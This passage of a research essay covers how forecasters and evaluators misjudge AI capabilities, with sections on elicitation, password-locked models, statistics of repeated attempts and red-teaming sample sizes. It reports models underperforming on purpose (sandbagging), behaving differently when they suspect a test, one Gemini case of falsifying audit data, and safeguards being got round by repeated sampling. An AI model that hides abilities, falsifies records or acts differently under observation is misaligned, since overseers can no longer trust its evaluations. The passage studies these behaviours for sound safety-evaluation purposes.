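All four outcomes were better than the participants expected, though a low probability isn't a mistake in itself, because a sensible forecaster spreads probability over several possible scores. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024 and how cheap green hydrogen would be. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

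The largest error in any of these sets concerns mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers with papers at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but still gave this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

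In one expert survey, the forecasts erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares milestones from the survey with what had happened by the time the article appeared. Experts had expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. But they had also expected it to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021 and to beat the best human players of Angry Birds by 2020, and it had done neither. Their forecast for answering factual questions that are easy to look up was off by only a year. The laundry result fits the previous section, where movement was the clearest case of a limit that still holds.

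By 2025, at least some forecasters no longer consistently underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who predicted, around the start of the year, how well AI would do on five tests by the end of it. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks. It was too low for operating a computer (60% against 72.6%) and for cybersecurity exercises (62% against 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (88% against 80.9%). But these forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so their success doesn't show that experts in general had improved.

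The forecasters did worse on dangerous abilities. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI found that many of them had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help, and that some had thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report higher risks.

These results suggest that selective memory can't explain the recent failures in the table. The forecasting questions were recorded before anyone knew which would be memorable, and since 2021 most errors on written and mathematical tests have been underestimates of what AI could do.

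### Benchmarks made from tasks that models failed

Researchers regularly collect tasks that current models can't do and publish them as benchmarks, which provides a large set of failures chosen in advance. For example, BIG-Bench Hard, which researchers at Google put together in 2022, has 23 kinds of task on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. In the paper that introduced it, a model that wrote out its reasoning beat the average rater on 17 of them.

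Other benchmarks lasted longer, though not by much.

| Benchmark | Score near release | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% | 88%, December 2024 | 5 years |
| FrontierMath (November 2024) | 2% | 94%, September 2026 | 22 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam (January 2025) | Under 10% | 37%, end of 2025 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3% | 77%, February 2026 | 11 months |
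| GDPx (November 2026) | 12% | – | – |

Of these, only the first ARC test and FrontierMath are close to saturation, the point at which the best models' scores are so high and so similar that a test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that saturation was more common in older ones and less common in those with more questions. Benchmarks that kept their questions private were about as saturated as public ones. This is some evidence that models weren't just memorising leaked answers, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

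Part of the rise in scores also comes from how organisers choose the questions, rather than from better models. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on any given run, and that the organisers keep only the 500 or so that it got wrong. Its starting score on the new benchmark is zero, but if they run the same model again, it will score about 50% without having improved. This matters for tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers discarded questions that leading models had answered correctly. However, this effect can't explain a rise from 2% to 94%.

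Benchmarks introduce another selection effect, because they need tasks with answers that a computer or an examiner can score. Managing a building project for a year is hard to score, so it makes an inconvenient benchmark and developers can't easily train a model on it. The tasks that appear in benchmarks are therefore probably among those that models will learn soonest.

Researchers can still find tasks that models fail. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on valuable professional work, such as chip design and biology, and no model scored above 12% in November 2026. Simple tasks that the best models can never do are harder to find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind researchers the same month, contains 544 easy questions chosen because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising. The five best models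 answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly in a single try, and got every group of related questions right at least once in four tries. They averaged only 85.8% when all four tries had to be right. The remaining failures therefore show that these models are unreliable, mostly at looking at pictures, but hardly any show that the models are unable to do the task. A tester who asked each question only once might easily mistake this unreliability for inability.

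### Forecasts that were too optimistic

People have also been wrong in the opposite direction. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Simon and Minsky were looking at much the same programs as Dreyfus. Simon extrapolated from what the programs could do and Dreyfus from what they could not, and neither approach reliably predicted when a machine would win at chess.

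These quotations are also a selected sample. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that the best-known predictions often sound more extravagant than they did in context. Simon, for example, thought that people would keep an advantage in many jobs, including rough manual work and dealing with others face to face. In the most extreme quotation, Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". It comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, and Minsky denied having said it. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists the quotation without mentioning any of this.

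Muehlhauser also describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. He concludes that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that afterwards few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The optimists' failed predictions seem to have made later experts cautious, perhaps too cautious.

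More recent optimists have mostly been wrong about how quickly AI would change particular jobs. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. But radiologists do much more than read scans, and nothing in 2021 could do their whole job. The United States now has more radiologists than it did in 2016, although this doesn't test Hinton's claim, since hospitals could keep hiring people even if a machine read scans better. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. When his son turned 16, Google's driverless taxis were a limited service in parts of Phoenix.

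The programmer Dan Luu tested optimists more systematically by scoring predictions from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, a set he had not chosen himself. He found that they were generally wrong and reasoned poorly. Ray Kurzweil, the best known of them, had a reputation for being right 86% of the time, but Luu scored the same predictions as only 7% correct.

Forecasters who expect very fast progress in AI itself have been closer, but have also overshot. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI taking over the work of improving itself within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd found AI company leaders slightly too optimistic, and estimated that what they promised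 in six months usually took six to eighteen. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year, double the actual score.

### Ed Zitron's predictions

*Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (Luu, 2026) examines predictions by the writer Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. To avoid picking the worst examples himself, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, read the posts it linked to, and removed any predictions that could not be proved false or had not yet been settled. He concludes that Zitron was "wrong on roughly everything". The study isn't rigorous, since Luu did the scoring alone, plainly found the material exasperating, and says the post almost certainly contains errors. He did leave out at least one prediction that Zitron's critics count as a failure. Zitron had said that OpenAI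 would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

Luu's list mixes two kinds of prediction, the first of which is about what models can do. Zitron argued in 2024 that models would stop improving, both because they would not get much better at avoiding false statements and because training data would run short. He had already said in March of that year that generative AI had peaked, as he recalls in *Godot Isn't Making it*. Models have improved greatly since, so these predictions failed in the same way as many of the claims in the table. In January 2026 he was still saying that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

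The others are about business. Zitron called Meta a dying company and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow, but each company's revenue rose by at least 14% in both 2024 and 2025. He thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was absurd, but Gemini reached 750 million. He saw no realistic buyer for the coding company Cursor, which sold for $60 billion. These errors are weak evidence of whether sceptics misjudge AI's abilities, because a company can lose money on an excellent model. For the same reason, OpenAI going bankrupt would not show that Zitron was right about what its models can do.

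Few of Zitron's capability predictions would have qualified for the table anyway, because they rarely name a task. One comes close: in 2024 he said that AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year". The Hacker News commenter simianwords listed this as a failure, but another commenter replied that "fixed" meant becoming a viable business, and that the prediction had therefore come true. Luu found that most of the predictions Zitron made after November 2025 either could not be proved false or had not yet come due. Zitron wrote that it wasn't very useful to attach things to time. Predictions without dates are harder to prove wrong, so we can learn less from his later ones.

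Sceptics do better with short deadlines. In *Review of past predictions*, Gary Marcus scored his own seven predictions for 2024 and judged them all nearly right, with a possible exception for o3. One was that nobody would find a robust solution to AI's false statements by the end of the year. He may have scored himself generously. Still, "not this year" is much easier to get right than "never", and a run of recent AI failures can support the short-term claim.

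### Do the errors run in one direction?

Over the whole sixty years, experts' errors about AI don't lean towards pessimism. Until about 1973 the most prominent errors were too optimistic, and Dreyfus was unusual in making the opposite mistake. The following decades are harder to judge because experts made fewer public forecasts. Forecasts showed no clear lean towards pessimism even shortly before language models became popular. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had been biased towards expecting faster progress than occurred.

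Since about 2021, most errors about what AI can do on a screen have been underestimates. Williams (2026) is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, but accepts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that people who expected fast progress seem to have a better record on capabilities than many of their critics. The pattern doesn't hold for everything AI affects. Forecasters have underestimated the revenue of AI companies, but Todd notes that most of them correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and optimists about driverless cars and radiology were years too early.

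The direction of forecasting errors could change again. Forecasters notice their mistakes, and those who underestimated progress in 2022 have had good reason to raise their estimates. Those who overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores by seven points had sensible arguments, including that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. In its review, Epoch AI found no convincing explanation for the error.

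## How can a model have an ability that its testers did not see?

Unlike forecasters, testers have a finished model to examine, but they can still underestimate it because its score depends on how they use it. They write the prompt, choose the software that connects the model to its tools, and decide how long it may work, how many attempts it gets and what counts as a failure. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits these choices is only a claim about one test set-up. Estimates of the elicitation gap, the amount by which a test understates what a model can do, range from nothing measurable to the equivalent of training the model with more than twenty times the computing power.

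### Prompts, tools and software

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews 14 post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its main training. They help with different skills, so the paper measures their benefits in a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model scores 40% on a maths test without a calculator and 60% with one. If reaching 60% without the calculator would have taken five times as much computing power in training, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

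Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and several had a gain of more than 20. A small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on factual and maths questions, although GPT-3 was trained with over 20 times as much computing power. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests. Fine-tuning a model to use such a technique usually cost less than 1% as much as its original training, so people can afford to improve a leading model even if they could not afford to train one.

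These figures are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied mostly on papers introducing new techniques, whose researchers had a reason to choose flattering tests. A gain can also look large just because extra training hardly helps on that test. When Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning again, using data from different models, they got a much lower figure. They also doubt that the gains multiply when someone combines several techniques.

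Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models, which leaves testers less to add. An experiment by METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed an early sign of this. METR gave 195 tasks, such as building a simple web server, to several versions of GPT-4 in the same basic software. The raw model, straight from its main training, succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30%. METR then rewrote the prompts, added tools, and had the model propose eight actions at every step for a second model to choose from. The score rose to 38%, but this increase was small enough to be chance. Two open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so extra software can also hide an ability. Both gains are rough estimates, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and had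 limited access for fine-tuning.

Testers call the software around a model a scaffold, and its importance has varied. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, compared scaffolds on SWE-bench, a set of software-fixing tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal scaffold. The difference has since shrunk, though perhaps only because scores were near the maximum.

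More recently, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested two commercial scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned to their own models. It compared time horizons, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, such as 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of random resamples of the results. GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in METR's software in only 14.5%. One possible reason is that people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering the user more help, although the test had no user.

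This comparison suggests that outside testers with a good general scaffold can get results close to the developer's on software tasks. It doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant, because it covers only two models and one kind of work, and METR's scaffolds were already decent.

### Computing time and repeated attempts

Too little computing time is now probably the bigger problem, at least in cybersecurity. A model that works for longer uses more tokens, and testers cap the number to control their costs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task on a set of hacking exercises increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The time horizon here is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The trend of improvement across models from the past year was also about 60% steeper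 at the higher cap, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person twice as long needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. One of its tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models tried this attack and a shorter one on an industrial control system. Their performance rose with the token budget, with no sign of levelling off.

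Each extra run costs little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the last. An attacker may need only one success, but testers have to pay for many tasks and several runs of each.

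Results in other subjects are more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. The table shows how much the average score rose when the token budget exceeded what published tests typically allow.

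| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

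The gain depends on the budget the testers start with. The typical budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were already large, and AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on both when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. On HealthBench, even 600 times the typical budget made almost no difference. AISI thinks more computing time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and a model giving medical advice can't do that. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, since it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

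Letting a model submit more than one answer in a run raised scores on all five benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the increase was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. Attackers often have this kind of feedback, because they can see whether they have broken in. McFadyen and colleagues gave each run credit for its best answer, and most scores were lower when they counted only the first answer or the last.

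Still, a model that runs out of tokens may have failed for another reason. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but a much larger budget made hardly any difference. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench did rise with spending. It also found that on another security benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models used. Testers can't tell from a single budget whether more tokens would have helped, so they have to try several and see whether the score is still rising at the largest.

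### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

The standard inability argument requires the model to fail even after fine-tuning, which can noticeably improve performance. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised the first-try success rate of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 2.0% to 7.7% on a set of hacking exercises. A second try added only one or two percentage points. It is hard to know whether the training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

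In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty by hiding abilities they knew the models had. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

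Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability on tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject also unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password.

Poor examples worked much less well. With examples from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden level, and adding more examples did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for weapons and hacking abilities, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with a model better than any human expert, since nobody could write good enough examples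 for it.

Testers without good examples can use reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to recognise right answers. In the experiment, this recovered most of the locked model's programming ability. It did worse in maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model and so rarely produced a right answer that could be rewarded. It failed completely with a model that the researchers had locked into producing random text. Reinforcement learning therefore seems least reliable for abilities that a model almost never shows, which may be the ones testers most need to find.

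Hidden abilities that arise naturally may also be harder to recover than these, because Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately trained the strong behaviour into their models. When they locked a toy model from the start of its training, unlocking it took two to four times as many examples. Their method also doesn't measure what a model could do with better tools.

### Broken tests and refusals

Sometimes a test records a failure even though the model succeeded. In METR's comparison of commercial scaffolds, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found the error by reading the records of tasks on which one scaffold had done much worse than the other, and corrected the scores. Testers who expect a model to fail, and have nothing to compare it with, are less likely to check the records.

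Testers make a similar error if they count refusals as failures. Greenblatt and colleagues note that many kinds of safety training seem to hide dangerous abilities rather than remove them, so a determined user can often recover them. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025. Low scores caused by refusals are therefore evidence about a model's safeguards, and to measure its abilities, testers need a version that does not refuse.

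### Sandbagging

A model could also fail tests on purpose. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that hides very dangerous hacking abilities during testing, so that its developer wrongly classifies it as a medium risk.

So far, there is evidence that models can underperform on purpose, but not that they choose to. According to AISI's trends report, some models can underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model that wrote that it intended to do badly. Other groups ran similar searches on models released in 2025 and found none either. But these searches would miss a model that held back without writing about it. Monitors also have trouble telling deliberate failures from honest mistakes, and models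 make more honest mistakes on hard tasks. This evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are much more capable.

Testers may not need to detect sandbagging to defeat it. AISI found that sandbagging was harder to spot in models that had learned to imitate weaker ones than in models directly instructed to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues also hid abilities by having models imitate a weaker one, and fine-tuning recovered most of those abilities. However, their models were not trying to resist the fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether fine-tuning would work as well on a capable model that was.

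### Awareness of being tested

Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and researchers often assume that this makes them behave better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team points to some support for this in Anthropic's system card for a Claude Opus model. The model misbehaved less often when it mentioned that it was being tested, and more often when Anthropic's researchers made it less likely to mention this.

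The team found a more complicated pattern in Google's own Gemini, which it tested on three sets of invented situations, including one in which a clinic must pass an audit but its patient records have gaps. Gemini behaved better than usual when its written reasoning described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and worse when it treated the situation as a puzzle or a role-play. In one case it called the situation a "classic AI ethics test" and "an incredibly clever puzzle", but still falsified the data.

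These are only correlations, and the team says it has no direct evidence that Gemini's beliefs caused its behaviour. The team also counted only cases in which Gemini clearly stated its suspicion. Even so, the result means that a test of behaviour can make a model look better or worse than it would be in real use.

In a test of ability, a model's awareness that it is being tested might even help. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle has good reason to do its best, and a score that is too high would not lead testers to miss an ability. Awareness threatens an inability argument mainly if the model uses it to hold back.

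### Which premises do these errors threaten?

Three of the six premises of the standard inability argument depend directly on elicitation: the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has, and the model will keep failing after release.

| Source of error | Premise it threatens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broken test | The model fails the tasks | It may have passed |
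| Refusals counted as failures | The model fails the tasks | It did not try |
| Too few attempts | The model fails the tasks | Another attempt might succeed |
| No fine-tuning | The model fails the tasks | The premise requires failure after fine-tuning |
| Weak prompts | Fine-tuning brings out its ability | Fine-tuning makes up for a weak prompt only if the examples are good |
| Too little computing time | Fine-tuning brings out its ability | A fine-tuned model can still run out of tokens |
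| Sandbagging | Fine-tuning brings out its ability | The model might resist the training |
| Missing tools | The model will go on failing | Users can add the tools later |
| Awareness of the test | The model will go on failing | It may act differently after release |

The premise that the model will keep failing is the hardest to support, because it depends on what other people will do with the model. Computing time that is too expensive for most attackers today may become cheap before the safety case expires. METR (2024) therefore tells testers to aim for a score that reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, rather than what it can do now. Davidson and colleagues suggest a buffer for the same reason, and give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of its attempts.

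Even perfect elicitation would show only what a model can do on the proxy tasks. It would not test the other three premises, which are that the red team has found the important ways to cause harm, that those ways require the skills in the proxy tasks, and that nobody outside the team will think of a better way.

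## What does a run of failed attempts show?

Suppose a model fails a task in all 50 attempts. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how often it is likely to succeed, but the failures do not prove that it cannot do the task.

Let *p* be the chance that the model succeeds on any one attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were 20%, 50 failures in a row would happen about once in 70,000 tests. If *p* were 1%, they would happen in 61% of tests. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make the run of failures less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives

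*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 50 failures, this upper bound is about 5.8%. Statisticians call it a 95% confidence bound because bounds calculated this way are too low at most 5% of the time. That does not mean there is a 95% chance that this model's success rate is below 5.8%. That chance also depends on how likely the model was to have the ability before the test was run.

A simpler version is the rule of three, which puts the bound at roughly 3/*n*, or 6% for 50 failures. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations without a single death or complication. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can rule out only death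 rates above about 6%. The exact formula also works for other levels of confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01, for 99% confidence, raises the bound for 50 failures to 8.8%.

### Rare successes

An upper bound of 5.8% is little reassurance if people can keep trying. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts on average. A test with 50 attempts would have no successes 99.5% of the time. But in 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%. This matters more for tasks that are easy to retry. Someone guessing at a way into a computer network can often try again with little effort, whereas each failed attempt to make a weapon uses up materials and time.

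A model with a low success rate can also be close to being able to do the task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, count a model as unable to solve a problem if it fails all 128 attempts, which puts its success rate below about 2.3%. In their example, a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, so it will probably fail all 128 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem 17% of the time. Testers who record only whole-task successes would have no warning of this jump. In the paper's experiments with invented kinds of algebra, multiplying a model's success rates on single steps predicted its success on longer problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

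Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repetition on refusals. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. An automated judge scored the answers. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to flag 63% of the requests, but Olmo's result suggests that the actual rate was lower. Refusing is different from being unable, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same.

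Researchers can estimate such rates with far fewer than 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity so that harmful answers became common, then corrected for the alteration. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. With this method, 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. However, the method requires a similar model that often does what is being measured, and it is probably easier to make a model more willing than more able.

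A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to give a particular dangerous answer even if it never gives that answer during the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated this probability for many versions of a request and extended the trend among the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. The fastest form of this method requires someone to write out the dangerous answer in advance, so it suits a chemical recipe better than a long attack on a network.

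### How many attempts are enough?

Testers can also reverse the calculation to work out beforehand how many failures they need. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set this out as a one-sided test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026). Testers choose a threshold, the success rate that would count as dangerous, and check whether the results justify concluding that the model's true rate is below it. With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model, they need 299 attempts, all of them failures. If they allow one success, they need 473 attempts. With a threshold of 0.1% and no successes, they need 2,995 attempts.

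The power of such a test is the chance that it clears a model that is below the threshold. With 299 attempts, a model that never succeeds always passes. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts passes 74% of the time, and one that succeeds on 0.5% passes only 22% of the time, although both are below the 1% threshold.

A test can also have too few attempts to show that any model is below the danger threshold. If the threshold is a 1% success rate, a model exactly at it has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test, so 100 failures would not be enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a dangerous ability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. That finding depends on which success rate one reads into a policy, because the same 100 failures would be more than enough if only a success rate above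 10% were dangerous.

Long tasks are expensive to run, so testers may want to stop early. But if they keep checking the results and stop as soon as these look good, they will make more errors than they planned for. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) calls this problem "peeking". Suppose testers want to clear only models with a success rate below 10%. They could clear a model after no successes in 29 attempts, at most one in 46, or at most two in 61. Used alone, each rule has about a 5% risk of clearing a model whose true success rate is 10%. If testers try the three rules in turn and clear the model when it passes any of them, the risk rises to 9%.

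Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets testers check after every attempt without this problem. Suppose a success rate of 10% is dangerous, 1% is acceptable, and testers accept a 5% risk of error in either direction. After each attempt, they divide the probability of the results so far at a 10% success rate by their probability at a 1% rate. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, and each success multiplies it by 10. The testers clear the model if the ratio falls below 1/19, reject it if the ratio rises above 19, and otherwise keep testing.

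In this example, 31 failures in a row are enough to clear the model, and one success along the way adds 25 to the number of failures needed. If the true rate is 1%, the test takes about 40 attempts on average, compared with 61 for a fixed-length test with the same error limits. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the ability is absent. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies Wald's test to AI agents, no other sequential test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average at the two chosen success rates.

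Developers usually test for several dangerous abilities at once, which gives them more chances to be wrong. If a model were exactly at the threshold for ten abilities and each test had a 5% risk of error, the developer would have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one of them. The simplest correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For ten abilities and a threshold of 1%, this raises the number of failures needed for each ability from 299 to 528. A developer needs the correction if it relies on each finding separately, but not if it makes the single claim that the model has none of the ten abilities. If the model does have one, the developer will make that claim wrongly only if the test for that ability misses it, and the risk of that is at most 5%.

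### When is a clean record strong evidence?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a result should change anyone's mind, which an upper bound does not measure. The ratio is the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds that the model is risky to a tenth of what they were. Kaur mainly compares a risky model, which gives harmful answers at a certain rate, with an acceptable one, which gives them half as often.

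AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. In a test of that size, if a risky model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and a safer model to 0.05%, a clean record is 0.77 times as likely from the risky model as from the safer one, which is weak evidence of safety. Exactly one harmful answer is 1.54 times as likely from the risky model, which is somewhat stronger evidence of risk. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio for a clean record is about 0.07. The risky model would give about five harmful answers on average, so seeing none would be surprising.

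A clean record and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence when the first divides the odds that the model is risky by as much as the second multiplies them. The risky model is about twice as likely to answer any given prompt harmfully, so the ratio for a single harmful answer is always about twice the ratio for a clean record. The two are therefore equally strong when the ratio is about 0.71 for a clean record and 1.41 for a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts, this happens when the risky model's rate is about 0.13%. A clean record is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer only above that rate. Above about 0.27%, a single harmful answer counts in the model's favour, because the risky model would probably have given more.

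| Risky model's rate | Chance that it gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Kaur examined eight sets of test prompts, the largest with 2,100, and concluded that current tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If missing a danger would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds that the danger exists start out even, testers would need to cut those odds a hundredfold. If the danger shows up on 0.01% of prompts, that takes about 92,000 prompts with no sign of it.

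The balance between clean records and failures applies only when comparing two rates. One confirmed success refutes a strict inability claim, but no number of failures proves it.

### What counts as a separate attempt?

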